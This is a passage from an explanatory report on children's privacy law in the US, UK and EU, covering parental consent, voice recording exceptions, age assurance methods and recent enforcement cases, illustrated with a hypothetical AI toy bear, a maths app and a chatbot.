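None of these methods proves that an adult is the child's parent. For example, an aunt with a valid driver's licence would pass even the strictest. The Rule only requires a method "reasonably calculated" to ensure that the person is the parent, so a maker does not break the law merely because one child gets around a check that meets this standard.

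The 2025 amendments added consent by text message. They also wrote into the Rule two methods the FTC had already approved, the personal questions in 2013 and the face match in 2015. Trained staff must confirm a face match, and operators must promptly delete the ID and face images. Consent by email or text requires a confirming step, which can be a second message, a letter or a phone call, because the child may have supplied the number and answered the first message.

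The FTC also made the card method easier by dropping the requirement to charge the parent. A safe harbour programme (an FTC-approved industry scheme that oversees its members' compliance) called this "a step backwards". It said that up to 11% of parents who were offered the card method used it if they knew they would get a refund. It also warned that children under 13 increasingly had debit cards. The FTC replied that the programme had given no data on cards held by under-13s, and predicted that more parents would use the method if there was no charge. However, the change may weaken the check, since a charge would show up on a parent's bank statement.

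Safe harbour programmes can approve consent methods that are not on the list for their members. Anyone can also ask the FTC to approve a new method, and the FTC must decide within 120 days. The FTC rejected a proposal to use software that estimates from a person's face whether they are an adult, but National Law Review reports that it left the applicants free to apply again.

### Separate consent for sharing with third parties

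Operators may use the email and text methods only if they do not "disclose" children's information. Disclosure means releasing identifiable information to anyone other than a supplier that supports the service's internal operations. These operations include keeping the service working, personalising its content and protecting its security. The supplier may not use the information for anything else.

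Under COPPA, a parent must be able to let an operator collect a child's data without also agreeing to its disclosure to third parties, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. Since 2025, operators have had to obtain separate verifiable consent for non-integral disclosures. The FTC treats a disclosure as integral if it is necessary to provide the product the consumer asked for. Disclosures for advertising, for payment or other benefit, or to train AI are not integral.

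Some businesses argued that a second request would tire parents without helping them, and a few suggested an unticked box in the original consent form. The FTC kept the requirement but let operators decide how to ask. They may do so during sign-up or later, for example when a child first tries a feature that shares data. In either case, the parent must take a distinct action to agree, and the operator must not steer or mislead them. An operator cannot make the child's participation depend on the parent agreeing to this sharing. The FTC dropped a sentence saying so from its proposed text only because it considered the ban already part of the Rule.

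For the example bear, most of this depends on the contract with the language-model provider. If the provider only generates replies, it probably supports internal operations, so the maker needs no separate consent and can use the text method. This is uncertain because the Rule's list of internal operations does not mention generating conversation. If the FTC read the list more narrowly, sending prompts to the provider would be a disclosure, though one integral to the toy's service. The father would still not have to consent separately, but the maker would have to describe the disclosure in its notices and could not rely on email or text consent. The maker can avoid the consent problem by using a card or ID check from the start.

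If the AI provider also trains its own models on a child's conversations with a toy, the toy maker must ask the parent for separate consent to that training, and the toy must still talk if the parent refuses. The provider must therefore be able to exclude one family's conversations from training. If the provider can't do this, the toy maker should not offer the choice or share the data for training.

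An analytics firm that only counts crashes in the parent app also supports internal operations. The firm becomes a third party if it combines the bear's data with data from other apps to sell reports on children's habits, and the maker then needs separate consent. The GDPR can apply to a firm's own uses even when they seem harmless. The ICO's *How do we ensure accountability in IoT products?* gives the example of a software kit supplier that compiles statistics to improve its own service. The supplier needs its own lawful basis for this. The supplier and the manufacturer must also work out whether they are separate or joint controllers.

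Parents may read a toy maker's notices and still not learn which companies handle their child's words. COPPA does not require the direct notice to parents or the online notice to name a supplier that only supports internal operations, so a maker can comply without naming a language model supplier in that role. Makers that name the supplier voluntarily would save parents and school buyers from having to ask.

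### The exception for audio files

In 2017, after receiving requests for an exemption, the FTC announced that in limited circumstances it would not enforce the consent requirement against companies that converted children's speech to text and deleted the recording almost immediately. Fenwick's *FTC’s New COPPA Guidance on Recording Children’s Voices* reports that the FTC's examples were voice searches and spoken commands, which the FTC recognised as valuable for children who cannot yet write.

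The 2025 amendments turned this policy into an exception in the Rule. An operator that qualifies needs neither consent nor a direct notice. Its online notice must still explain what it uses the recordings for and state that it deletes them immediately. To qualify, the operator has to meet five conditions:

1. It collects a recording of the child's voice and no other personal information. The bear also transmits a serial number and an IP address, which count too. Another exception allows such identifiers for internal operations, but it too applies only if the operator collects nothing else. Read literally, a maker could not combine the two exceptions. The FTC can hardly have meant this, since every internet request carries an IP address, but the wording leaves some doubt.
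2. It uses the recording to respond to the child's specific request. "Tell me a story about a fox" is a request, but "Ella pushed me at school" may not be. The bear would also have trouble if it asked a child's name, because the 2017 policy did not cover operators that requested personal information by voice, as Hunton Andrews Kurth's *FTC Issues Policy Statement on COPPA and Voice Recordings* explains.
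3. It uses the recording for nothing else. Improving speech recognition would break this condition. So would telling two sisters apart, and BakerHostetler's *From the Mouths of Babes* noted that the 2017 policy made no exception for identifying speakers.
4. It does not disclose the recording. A speech recognition supplier that only returns a transcript would normally count as support for internal operations, but one that keeps the recording for its own research would not.
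5. It deletes the recording immediately after responding.

A toy that deletes the recording but keeps the transcript still needs a parent's consent. The transcript, linked to an account or device number, is further personal information, and the maker has used the recording for more than the reply. Curio stores transcripts, so it needs consent. A toy that remembers earlier conversations needs consent for the same reasons, even if it saves only one line, such as "has a classmate called Ella".

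A simpler toy could qualify if, when a child says "play a lullaby", it sends the recording, receives a command and deletes everything. BakerHostetler suggested that a toy might transcribe only certain key terms, so that it does not pick up whatever else a child says. A conversational toy without memory would come closer to qualifying than the example bear, but its maker would also have to stop the model provider from logging prompts. Toys with cameras get no similar exception. One safe harbour programme asked the FTC to cover photos that a service turns into a cartoon avatar and then deletes, but the FTC declined because it did not have enough evidence.

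### Parental consent under Article 8 of the GDPR

Article 8 covers only consent for online services that a company offers directly to a child. The bear's service is probably one of these, even though a parent buys the toy and opens the account, because the child is the one who talks to it.

A parent must consent for children under 16 in Germany and Ireland, under 15 in France, and under 14 in Austria and Italy. In the UK the threshold is 13, according to the ICO's *How do we ensure our IoT products process information lawfully?* These differences affect the maths app but not the bear, whose users are 4 to 8. A 13-year-old in Manchester can consent for herself, while her cousin in Cork needs a parent's consent until he turns 16. The ICO advises companies to consider asking for consent again once a young person is old enough to give it.

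The GDPR requires the company to make "reasonable efforts" to verify that a person with parental responsibility has consented, taking into account available technology, but it doesn't list approved methods. In its 2020 guidelines on consent, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said an email might be enough where the risk is low, but higher risks might call for more proof. One of its examples is a one-cent bank transfer, with a note in the payment description confirming that the account holder has parental responsibility. Because the bear records open-ended talk from young children, its maker should use something stronger than email. A card check it already uses in the US would be reasonable. Keeping copies of parents' passports would be hard to reconcile with data minimisation.

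European consent must also meet conditions that COPPA does not set out in the same way. The ICO requires a separate choice for each purpose, kept separate from the terms and conditions, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Labels that make parents feel guilty for refusing, or a more prominent "yes" button, can invalidate their consent. The bear has no screen, so its maker should put these requests in the parent app and spread them out. One of the ICO's examples of bad practice is a smartwatch with 20 set-up steps that ask for one choice after another.

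### Using a contract or legitimate interests instead

Consent is a poor legal basis for processing data that a product needs to work. The ICO gives the example of a parent who buys a GPS tracker for an eight-year-old. The tracker needs the child's location, so the parent cannot refuse tracking and still use it. The ICO says the maker should rely on performance of a contract instead. By the same reasoning, the maker of a talking toy bear could rely on its contract with the parent to process the child's speech and generate a reply.

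Article 6 allows the contract basis only for a contract "to which the data subject is party", and the data subject here is the child, not the parent who bought the toy. The ICO does not discuss this difficulty, but a German or Irish regulator might read the wording literally. The maker could write its terms so that the parent also enters into the contract on the child's behalf, or it could rely on legitimate interests for generating replies. If it relies on legitimate interests, Article 6 requires it to show that it needs the data and to give particular weight to the child's interests, and the parent can object on the child's behalf.

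A contract covers only the data processing that the service needs, so it would not cover marketing or a supplier's research. Memory is harder to classify, because it is one of the features advertised on the bear's box, but the bear can hold a conversation without it. It is safer to make memory optional and keep it off until the parent consents.

If the law treats the remark about a stomach ache as health data, neither basis is enough, because the maker also needs explicit consent. This requires a clear statement from the parent. In one of the ICO's examples, a fitness watch requests explicit consent before it uses heart-rate data.

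According to Mondaq, the ICO fined an online platform £14 million in February 2026 after finding, among other things, that it had no lawful basis for using the data of children under 13.

The maker may also need consent under the EU's ePrivacy Directive, which restricts storing information on a person's device or reading information from it, whether or not the information is personal. The directive and its UK equivalent, the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations (PECR), require consent unless an exemption applies, such as when access is strictly necessary for a service the user has requested. Trethowans notes that these rules apply to smart products as well as websites. The strict necessity exemption covers reading the bear's microphone data to answer a child, but not reading a log of how often the child plays. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a UK exemption for statistics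 that a company collects solely to improve its own service, as long as it informs users and lets them object. A maker that relies on legitimate interests for its analytics under the GDPR may therefore still need consent to read that data from a bear in Dublin or Berlin.

### Siblings and visitors

A parent can consent for both of his daughters, but the notice should make clear that the bear will record each of them. He cannot consent for their friends. BakerHostetler made this point about play dates in its comments on the 2017 policy, and the Rule contains no exception for visiting children. Read strictly, COPPA would require the maker to reach a visitor's parents before the bear recorded the child, which is hardly possible.

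In Europe, legitimate interests are the most plausible legal basis for processing a visiting child's words just long enough for the toy to answer. Saving those words to the owner's profile would be much harder to justify. If the visitor mentions an illness, the maker should not keep the remark, because it does not have explicit consent from that child's parents.

The ICO suggests giving each regular user an account, which would work for siblings. It also gives the example of a speaker that detects an unfamiliar voice and sends a notice to the app. To do this, the bear would have to compare voiceprints, so its maker would have to collect biometric data from visitors to protect their privacy. The ICO's *Consultation on draft guidance on consumer Internet of Things products and services* records that several respondents asked for more detail on informing people who share a device. The final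 guidance still leaves most of the design to manufacturers.

A button that a child must hold down to talk would prevent most accidental recording. The toy could also have a guest mode that saves nothing, although the family would have to remember to turn it on. Deleting unsaved speech after each reply would protect visitors even if the family forgot. These measures would reduce the problem under COPPA but not fully solve it, because even a brief recording counts as collection.

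### The example bear in four markets

The maker could use the following plan, which assumes that memory is optional and that suppliers use the data only for the bear unless the parent agrees to other uses.

| | US | UK | Ireland | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When a parent must consent | Before collection from a child under 13, with few exceptions | If the maker relies on consent and the child is under 13 | If the maker relies on consent and the child is under 16 | If the maker relies on consent and the child is under 16 |
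| Checking the parent | A listed method or one that meets the same standard; preferably a card or ID check | Reasonable efforts; the same card check should do | Reasonable efforts; the same card check should do | Reasonable efforts; the same card check should do |
| Generating replies | Verifiable consent | Contract, following the ICO's tracker example | Legitimate interests, or a contract that includes the child | Legitimate interests, or a contract that includes the child |
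| Remarks about health | The same verifiable consent | Explicit consent | Explicit consent | Explicit consent |
| Memory of earlier talks | The same consent, if the notice describes the memory | Separate consent; off by default | Separate consent; off by default | Separate consent; off by default |
| Usage statistics for the maker | No separate consent if they only support internal operations | Clear information and a way to object, if the PECR exemption applies | Consent to read them from the bear | Consent to read them from the bear |
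| A supplier's own uses | Separate verifiable consent | Separate consent | Separate consent | Separate consent |

The maker could use one set-up process in all four countries by showing every family the European choices and applying the American identity check. American parents would get options that COPPA does not require, and European parents would face a stricter check than some regulators might expect. The maker would still need local notices, including one in German. The maths app needs a separate process because, under COPPA, a school that buys it may sometimes consent in place of the parents.

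### Whether consent protects children

Critics object that consent gives parents more work without making children safer. The Future of Privacy Forum (2023) reports that parents often do not know what verifiable consent is or why a company is asking for it. Children tend to ask while a parent is cooking, driving or working, and a busy parent may approve any request just to get the toy running. The ICO similarly warns that unnecessary requests train people to accept them blindly. Some verification methods also reduce the parent's own privacy by requiring an ID number or a face scan.

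Reading privacy notices more carefully would only partly help parents. A mother who reads every line of an AI toy bear's notice can decide whether she wants a toy to remember her son's worries, but she still cannot tell whether the model provider deletes its logs or whether the toy maker's contracts and security are adequate.

One argument for parental control is that a six-year-old cannot make decisions about personal data, and without parental consent the company that profits from the data would make them alone. Parents also know things that a company does not, such as whether a custody dispute makes a record of the child's conversations dangerous. Requiring consent lets parents refuse. When parents did not finish the Xbox sign-up, their children had a legal right to have their data deleted, and the government could enforce it because Microsoft had never obtained consent. Notices help regulators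 by committing a company to a description that regulators can compare with what its product actually sends.

Some of the burden of verifying parents is avoidable. Commenters told the FTC that app stores and device makers could verify a parent once on behalf of many apps. A group of state attorneys general said this might reduce how often parents have to hand over sensitive information, and the safe harbour programme kidSAFE said it would cut costs for small developers. The FTC has agreed in general terms that platforms could play an important role, but its list of approved methods does not include a platform-based one. Verifying the parent once seems sensible, as long as that check is not treated as agreement to every app's data practices, because the parent would then know even less about each app than now.

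The objection to relying on parental consent is strongest where a parent has no real choice, as when a toy bear cannot speak without sending the child's words to a server. Consent then does little to protect the child, and limits on what the maker may collect and keep do more. Consent is more useful for memory, advertising and suppliers' own uses of the data, because a parent can refuse these and the child still has a working toy.

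## Establishing a user's age

Most of the duties described so far depend on whether a user is a child. The maker of an AI toy for small children already knows that its users are children, but a company whose users include both children and adults may have to check their ages. Some age checks collect more sensitive data than the product itself does.

### When an age check does not help

Under COPPA, the operator of a service aimed primarily at children must treat every user as a child. If the example bear scanned a user's face and estimated his age at 40, the maker would still have to protect his conversation as it would a child's, so the scan would only add a face image to the data the maker holds.

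European regulators reach a similar result through proportionality. The European Data Protection Board's *Statement 1/2025 on Age Assurance* (2025) gives the example of a provider that checks every user's age even though its content suits all ages and carries no risk. Those checks would be neither necessary nor proportionate. The bear does carry risks, but they come from recording and storing what children say, and an age check would not reduce them. If the maker wants to choose stories to suit a child's age, a parent can pick an age band in the app.

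The maker of the example maths app, for ages 8 to 14, needs to check ages only in the UK, where users aged 13 and 14 can consent for themselves and the maker has to distinguish them from younger users. In the US, Ireland and Germany, it can treat all users alike. A birth year from the parent or school is probably enough, because the app has no adult content and a mistake would do limited harm.

A separate edition of a toy or app for ages 12 to 18 could be a mixed audience service under COPPA. Such a service is allowed to screen users by age. If a 12-year-old passes as 13 or older, the maker collects that child's answers without a parent's consent.

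Establishing age is harder still for a general chatbot that adults use at work and children use for homework. COPPA does not require its provider to ask users' ages, but the UK's Children's Code is stricter. According to the ICO's *Reddit issued with £14.47m fine for children’s privacy failures* (2026), a company can either give all its users the Code's full protections or check ages in proportion to the risk. If it sets a minimum age, it must enforce that age with robust checks. A chatbot provider whose terms ban under-13s therefore has a reason to check users' ages.

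### Comparing the methods

| Method | Accuracy | Data collected | How a child could evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral self-declaration | Depends on the user's honesty | Birth date or year | Enter an earlier year |
| Parental confirmation | Good if the person is a parent and answers honestly | The child's age, the parent's contact details and any proof of parenthood | Pose as the parent, or persuade the parent to lie |
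| Document check | High, if the document belongs to the user | ID details, and usually a face image to match them | Borrow an older person's ID |
| Facial age estimation | Good far from the age limit, poor close to it | A face image or short video | Ask someone older to pose |
| Voice age estimation | Uncertain, with few independent tests | A voice recording | Ask someone older to speak, or play a recording |
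| App store or device signal | As good as the age entered when someone set up the account | An age range | Use a parent's device, or an account with a false birth date |

Self-declaration collects the least data and is the easiest method to get around. COPPA requires a mixed audience service to ask for age neutrally, without defaulting to a particular age or encouraging users to lie. A menu of birth years meets this standard, but a button marked "I am 13 or over" does not, because children can see which answer to give. In 2025 the Global Privacy Enforcement Network, a group of national privacy regulators, examined almost 900 websites and apps used by children. The regulators' staff got around the age checks on 72% of them, most often where the service relied on self-declaration, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *An analysis of the ICO’s Reddit decision and Ofcom’s comparable powers*. These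 testers were adults, but entering an earlier birth year takes no expertise.

Parental confirmation suits products that already involve a parent in the set-up, such as the maths app when families buy it. It is less suitable for the chatbot because most of its users are adults, who have no reason to involve a parent.

Document checks work best for confirming that someone is an adult. Many 13-year-olds don't have a driver's licence or passport readily available, so a chatbot that accepted only documents as proof of age would exclude teenagers who are old enough to use it.

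The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) independently tests software that estimates age from facial images. In May 2024 it reported on software from six developers. The most accurate had an average error of 3.1 years on a set of visa photos, down from 4.3 years for the most accurate software tested on the same photos in 2014. Errors were almost always larger for female faces. The averages cover people of many ages, so they do not give the error rate for 12-year-olds, but they show why software struggles to tell a child of 12 from one of 14. NIST continues to test new versions, and a buyer should look up results for the exact version on offer and for users near the relevant age.

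Estimating age from a user's voice would be the most natural method for a talking product, but no public test programme of comparable size exists for it. Boys' voices also break at such different ages that pitch is a poor guide to whether a boy has turned 13.

App stores and operating systems can give apps a user's age range so that each app doesn't have to run its own check. Apple, for example, lets a parent share a child's age range with an app without revealing the birth date. The developer receives less data than it would from a face scan, but the range is only as reliable as the birth date on the account. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, as signed in October 2025, requires operating systems to send apps an age range from January 2027. The act treats a developer that receives the range as knowing it, so a chatbot provider could not ignore a range that shows a user is under 13.

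Some companies instead infer age from behaviour, such as what a user types or when the user is online. In *Age Assurance* (March 2026), the ICO and Ofcom, the UK regulator for online safety, jointly reject self-declaration as a way of keeping out underage users. The ICO also considers current profiling-based methods not effective enough, according to Inside Privacy's *Ofcom and ICO Issue Joint Statement on Age Assurance*. Ofcom considers facial estimation and digital identity services capable of being "highly effective", the standard it applies to pornography and some other harmful content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications and Information Commissioner's Office adopted joint statement*. But a tool good enough to keep children off a pornography site may not be able to enforce a limit of 13. A service that wants to keep out under-18s can require users to look well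 over 18, while one that welcomes 13-year-olds cannot require them to look much older than they are.

### What an error rate means in practice

Suppose the chatbot has 100,000 users, 20,000 of them under 13. Its age estimation tool mistakes 8% of the children for users 13 or older, and 5% of the other users for children under 13.

| | Under 13 | 13 or over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as under 13 | 18,400 | 4,000 | 22,400 |
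| Passed as 13 or over | 1,600 | 76,000 | 77,600 |

The tool misses 1,600 children and flags 4,000 older users, who make up about 18% of everyone it flags. That share depends heavily on how many of the service's users are children. If only 2,000 of the 100,000 users were under 13, the same tool would miss 160 children and flag 1,840, but it would also flag 4,900 older users, who would make up 73% of everyone flagged. A supplier's accuracy figure is therefore of little use to a buyer who has no estimate of how many users are children.

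The provider could pass only people whom the tool estimates to be at least 16, which would catch more of the 1,600 but also stop many more 13- to 15-year-olds. Whatever the threshold, wrongly flagged users need a way to appeal, which often means showing ID. Discord, a chat platform, disclosed in 2025 that a breach may have exposed the government IDs of about 70,000 users. A supplier had collected them to review age appeals, according to a report carried by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US privacy group. Checking ID after a face scan can therefore create a more sensitive store of data than the scan did.

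### The conflict within COPPA

Photos of faces, voice recordings and government ID numbers all count as personal information under COPPA. If a mixed audience service scans a ten-year-old's face to find out whether she needs a parent's consent, it has already collected data that required consent.

Checking ages can also leave a general-audience service worse off legally. The chatbot's provider may not know that it has a ten-year-old user until the scan reveals it, and COPPA's other duties then apply. A competitor that never asks can remain unaware that it has such users. Julie Dawson of Yoti, a company that sells age checks, calls this the "actual knowledge" paradox in IAPP's *FTC policy statement signals COPPA enforcement flexibility around age verification practices*.

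When the FTC amended the Rule in 2025, it refused to exempt photos that a company collects only to check age. McDermott's *FTC issues COPPA Policy Statement to provide enforcement discretion* reports that Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chair, supported the amendments but considered the lack of an exception for age verification a missed opportunity. A year later, under Ferguson, the FTC promised not to sue over much of what it had refused to exempt, but it did not change the Rule.

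### The FTC's policy statement of February 2026

In the FTC's *COPPA* enforcement policy statement of 25 February 2026, the agency said it would not take action against a mixed audience or general audience service for collecting personal information without parental consent in order to determine a user's age. It used "age verification" broadly, to include estimating age from a face and inferring it from other signals as well as checking documents. The operator has to meet six conditions:

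1. It uses and discloses the information only to determine age. The chatbot's provider could not keep users' selfies to train an image model.
2. It shares the information only with third parties that it has taken reasonable steps to vet. They must promise in writing to protect the information, use it for nothing else and delete it promptly after the check.
3. It keeps the information only as long as the check requires, then deletes it promptly.
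4. It tells parents and children clearly, in its privacy policy, what it collects for the check.
5. It protects the information with reasonable security safeguards.
6. It takes reasonable steps to establish that the method is likely to give reasonably accurate results.

The FTC set no maximum error rate for the sixth condition, so it is unclear whether a tool that misses 8% of children is "reasonably accurate." An operator should therefore keep the test results it relied on when choosing the tool.

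The operator must also comply with COPPA in every other respect. If the chatbot's scan identifies a user as 11, the provider must obtain a parent's consent before it collects anything else that requires consent. The promise does not cover services aimed primarily at children, so neither the bear's maker nor the maker of the maths app for ages 8 to 14 can use it to justify scanning faces. The maker of the separate edition for ages 12 to 18 could rely on it if that edition is a mixed audience service.

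The policy gives companies no legal rights, and the FTC can still withdraw it or investigate individual cases. McDermott points out that it does not bind state attorneys general. It also does not affect duties under the GDPR.

The FTC promised to begin a review of the Rule "in the coming months". On 30 March 2026, an adviser to Ferguson said the agency was considering changes to address age verification (Dinzeo, 2026, *US FTC getting closer to modifying COPPA rule*). The FTC does not appear to have published a proposed amendment since. The policy remains in force until the FTC withdraws it or publishes final amendments on age verification.

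### Supporters and critics of the policy

Ferguson and his fellow commissioner Mark Meador had already backed age verification at an FTC workshop in January 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Signals Relaxed COPPA Enforcement for Age Verification Technologies* reports that they treated it as essential to modern COPPA compliance, although speakers left questions about accuracy, evasion and responsibility unresolved. Pillsbury explains the policy's rationale much as Dawson does, saying that tools meant to protect children could themselves trigger COPPA's obligations. Dawson welcomed the policy, but Yoti also stands to gain from it.

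Some critics object to the method the FTC chose. Ben Sperry, a lawyer, argues in *COPPA, Age Verification, and the FTC’s Enforcement End Run* (2026) that the agency is trying to protect children by relaxing the law that Congress wrote to protect them. The FTC could announce a policy without public notice and comment, but amending the Rule would require both, as Keller and Heckman's *FTC Issues COPPA Enforcement Policy Statement Promoting Age-Verification Technology* notes.

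Privacy groups worry more about the data collected for age checks. David Greene of the Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that collecting it creates the threats COPPA is meant to address, and pointed to past breaches. In March 2026 a coalition asked the FTC to revise the policy and begin writing binding standards (Center for Digital Democracy, *Call for the FTC to Revise Its COPPA Age Verification Enforcement Policy*, 2026). One critic in EPIC's *FTC Should Develop Privacy-Protective Age Assurance Standards, Leading Orgs Say* said the policy set a weaker standard for children's facial scans and behavioural profiles than the FTC's own rules do. EPIC's position was more mixed. Its lawyer Suzanne Bernstein first credited the FTC with requiring safeguards against misuse and poor security, and later asked it to strengthen them.

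The privacy groups are right that the safeguards are weak when data is collected. A ten-year-old is unlikely to read a privacy policy before looking into the camera, and the child's parents may never learn that the scan happened. But requiring a parent's consent before each check would defeat its purpose, because the provider would first have to know which users were children. A better rule could let companies check without consent but require them to use the least intrusive method that works. The European Data Protection Board's principles include that requirement, but the FTC's conditions do not.

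### The European Data Protection Board's principles

The Board adopted ten principles in February 2025. They are guidance on how the GDPR applies to age assurance, and the chatbot's provider could apply them in the EU as follows:

1. Rights and freedoms: put the child's best interests first, and consider children's right to information as well as their safety. Keeping every teenager away from a useful homework tool has a cost.
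2. Proportionality: show that the risks justify a check, and use the least intrusive method that is effective. Age assurance will often require a DPIA first.
3. Preventing data protection risks: do not use the check to identify, locate, profile or track anyone, and offer another method to people who cannot or will not use the first.
4. Purpose limitation and minimisation: collect only the age-related fact needed. If the limit is 13, the provider needs "over" or "under", not a birth date.
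5. Effectiveness: choose a method that is accessible, reliable and hard to trick. The Board considers robustness almost meaningless for self-declaration, which depends on the user's goodwill.
6. Lawfulness, fairness and transparency: have a lawful basis for the check itself, and explain it beforehand in words that children understand.
7. Automated decisions: give people a way to challenge a wrong result, with human involvement where appropriate. The 4,000 older users in the example would need this.
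8. Data protection by design and by default: favour checks that run on the user's own device and let the user control what the provider learns.
9. Security: keep data briefly, if at all. The Board suggests keeping no record of the personal data once the check is complete.
10. Accountability: document who is responsible for each step, and let regulators audit the system.

An age token can apply the fourth and eighth principles together. A separate company checks the user's age once and issues a digital token that confirms only that the user is over 13. The chatbot's provider accepts the token without seeing a face or a document. The Board also recommends single-use tokens, which make it harder to link a person's visits to different services, and zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic methods of proving a statement true without revealing anything else. The issuing company still has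 to see some evidence of age, so the user has to trust that company instead of the chatbot's provider.

### UK fines on Reddit, MediaLab and TikTok

Reddit, the online forum, banned under-13s in its terms but had no measures to check users' ages until July 2025. The ICO's *Reddit, Inc* (2026) records a £14,472,500 fine for breaking the UK GDPR's rules on lawful processing, children's consent and data protection impact assessments.

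The ICO rejected every lawful basis that Reddit might have used for under-13s. Consent failed because Reddit had not made sure that parents gave it. Reddit also claimed a contract with its users, but its terms banned under-13s, so they had no offer to accept. Legitimate interests failed because Reddit's interests did not outweigh the children's, as Addleshaw Goddard explain. The ICO also decided that moderators could not make up for missing age checks, because they usually remove harmful content only after it has been available for a while.

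Reddit said the ICO's interpretation would force it to collect more private information (Figueiredo, 2026, *Reddit to appeal UK fine of £14.5m*). This concern is reasonable if every visitor has to upload a passport, but weaker if the company can accept an age token or give everyone the protections that children need.

Reddit appealed the fine on 1 April 2026 and was due a tribunal hearing in March 2027, but the ICO announced on 4 December 2026 that Reddit had withdrawn the appeal, which made the fine final (Wraight, 2026, *ICO's £14.47m fine on Reddit becomes final as appeal is withdrawn*). Reddit told Smalley that it still disagrees with the decision (2026, *Reddit agrees to nearly $19 million fine*). No tribunal has ruled on the ICO's reasoning, so another company could contest it. Since July 2025, Reddit has asked new users to declare their age and has verified age for mature content.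 The ICO has told Reddit that self-declaration is easy to bypass and is keeping Reddit's practices under review.

In February 2026, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined MediaLab, the owner of the image-sharing site Imgur, £247,590. Imgur had no age checks, no parental consent or other lawful basis for using under-13s' data, and no data protection impact assessment. Imgur had blocked UK visitors in September 2025, but the ICO still fined MediaLab for what it had done before then.

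TikTok asked users for a birth date, but both sides in its case accepted that children under 13 had entered false dates and used the service, as the Upper Tribunal recorded. The ICO fined TikTok £12.7 million in 2023 for using these children's data without parental consent. TikTok argued that users' videos were artistic expression and that its processing therefore qualified for special treatment under data protection law. The tribunal rejected this argument in August 2026. *TikTok loses court battle over £12.7m child privacy fine* (Harris-Davison, 2026) reports the tribunal's remark that TikTok had "made the operational and commercial choice not to require corroboration" of users' ages. This remark is not a ruling on which age checks the law requires, because the dispute was about artistic purposes. TikTok dropped its appeal in September and agreed to pay the fine (The News International,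 *TikTok drops appeal, agrees to pay £12.7m child data fine*, 2026).

### Italy's fine on the maker of Replika

Replika is a chatbot that acts as a virtual friend, which makes it the closest of these products to a talking toy. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, Replika's US maker, to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority had found that Replika did not block users even when they said they were underage.

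The authority fined Luka €5 million in 2025. It found that Luka had not identified a lawful basis for its processing as of February 2023, had given users an inadequate privacy notice and had not checked ages despite claiming to exclude minors. Luka later introduced an age check, but the authority found it still deficient.

The decision applied to an AI companion the same reasoning that the ICO later applied to Reddit. It is also relevant to what a chatbot does after sign-up. If a user who declared an age of 20 later mentions being ten, the provider should have a process for checking and restricting the account, because otherwise the age check relies only on what the user claimed at sign-up.

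### US settlements with Disney and TikTok

In September 2025 Disney agreed to pay $10 million over videos it had posted on YouTube. YouTube asks uploaders to mark videos that are "made for kids", and it turns off personalised advertising and some other features on those videos. According to the FTC, Disney set the label for whole channels rather than individual videos, so some children's videos were mislabelled. YouTube could then collect viewers' data for targeted advertising without parental consent. YouTube had told Disney in 2020 that it had corrected the labels on more than 300 videos.

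The settlement requires Disney to review whether its videos need the label. This duty ends if YouTube starts using age assurance that can determine the age or age range of all its users, or if it abolishes the label. The clause shows that the FTC is willing to let protection depend on the viewer's age instead of the video's intended audience. That could protect a child who watches a video made for adults, but YouTube would have to establish the age of every adult too. Because Disney settled, no court decided whether its labelling broke the law, and the clause binds only Disney.

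TikTok's $400 million COPPA settlement, described earlier, ended a suit that the Justice Department brought in 2024. According to Claims Journal's *TikTok to Pay $400 Million to Settle DOJ Child Privacy Case* (2026), the government alleged that TikTok had let millions of children under 13 create accounts without their parents' consent. Its complaint also alleged that people could avoid the age screen by signing up through accounts with other services, such as Google, without giving TikTok a birth date. TikTok classed these accounts as "age unknown". A developer that offers several ways to sign in should therefore apply the same age check to each one.

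TikTok did not admit wrongdoing (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026), and the Justice Department specified no action against the company beyond the payment (Sasipornkarn, *TikTok to pay $400m to settle US children's privacy case*, 2026). The settlement therefore left no ruling or published standard on how TikTok should check ages. The last $100 million depends on a court vacating the earlier consent decree (Paganini, *TikTok Settles U.S. Child Privacy Case for $400 Million*, 2026). A federal judge refused to vacate it in September 2026, which has left that payment in doubt.

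## Personalisation, profiling and advertising

Makers of AI toys and learning apps use the word "personalisation" for several practices that the law treats differently. The example maths app adapts a lesson by picking an easier exercise after a wrong answer. The example bear uses what a child told it earlier when it asks whether she has made up with Ella. Either product could also prompt a child to keep using it, for instance by warning her that a ten-day streak is about to end, or show her adverts chosen to suit her interests.

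| Use | COPPA | GDPR and UK GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting a lesson | Lawful with parental consent, or without it in the few cases where the service collects only an identifier | Lawful with a lawful basis, but it is profiling; stricter rules apply to significant automated decisions |
| Remembering a child | Lawful with parental consent, if the notice describes it | Needs its own lawful basis, and explicit consent for remarks about health |
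| Prompting a child to keep using the product | No specific ban, but the FTC can act against unfair practices | Must be fair; the Children's Code advises against using data to extend play |
| Targeting adverts by behaviour | Needs a parent's opt-in consent and must be off by default | Needs a lawful basis, in practice consent, and must stop if the child or parent objects |

### Support for internal operations

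COPPA lets an operator collect a persistent identifier, such as a cookie number, without a parent's consent if it collects no other personal information and uses the identifier only to support the service's internal operations. The list in eCFR's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)* covers activities necessary to:

- maintain the service or analyse how it functions
- perform network communications
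- authenticate users or personalise content
- serve contextual advertising or limit how often an advert appears
- protect the security of the user or the service
- comply with the law
- fulfil certain requests from a child

Beyond these activities, the operator may not use the identifier to contact a specific person or amass a profile of them.

Personalising content can look similar to amassing a profile. In 2013 the FTC gave saved game scores and chosen characters as examples of personalisation. A free web version of the maths app with no accounts could therefore use a cookie to remember a visitor's difficulty setting. If it also recorded which fractions the visitor got wrong, the exception would no longer apply, because information about a child combined with an identifier counts as further personal information. The full app and the bear already collect more than an identifier, so both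 need consent.

A group of state attorneys general asked the FTC to limit personalisation to "user-driven" features, such as a layout that a child chooses, and to exclude anything based on what users search for, buy or watch. Other commenters replied that the distinction was unclear and that children can benefit when software chooses for them, especially in education. The FTC agreed with these commenters and did not change the definition.

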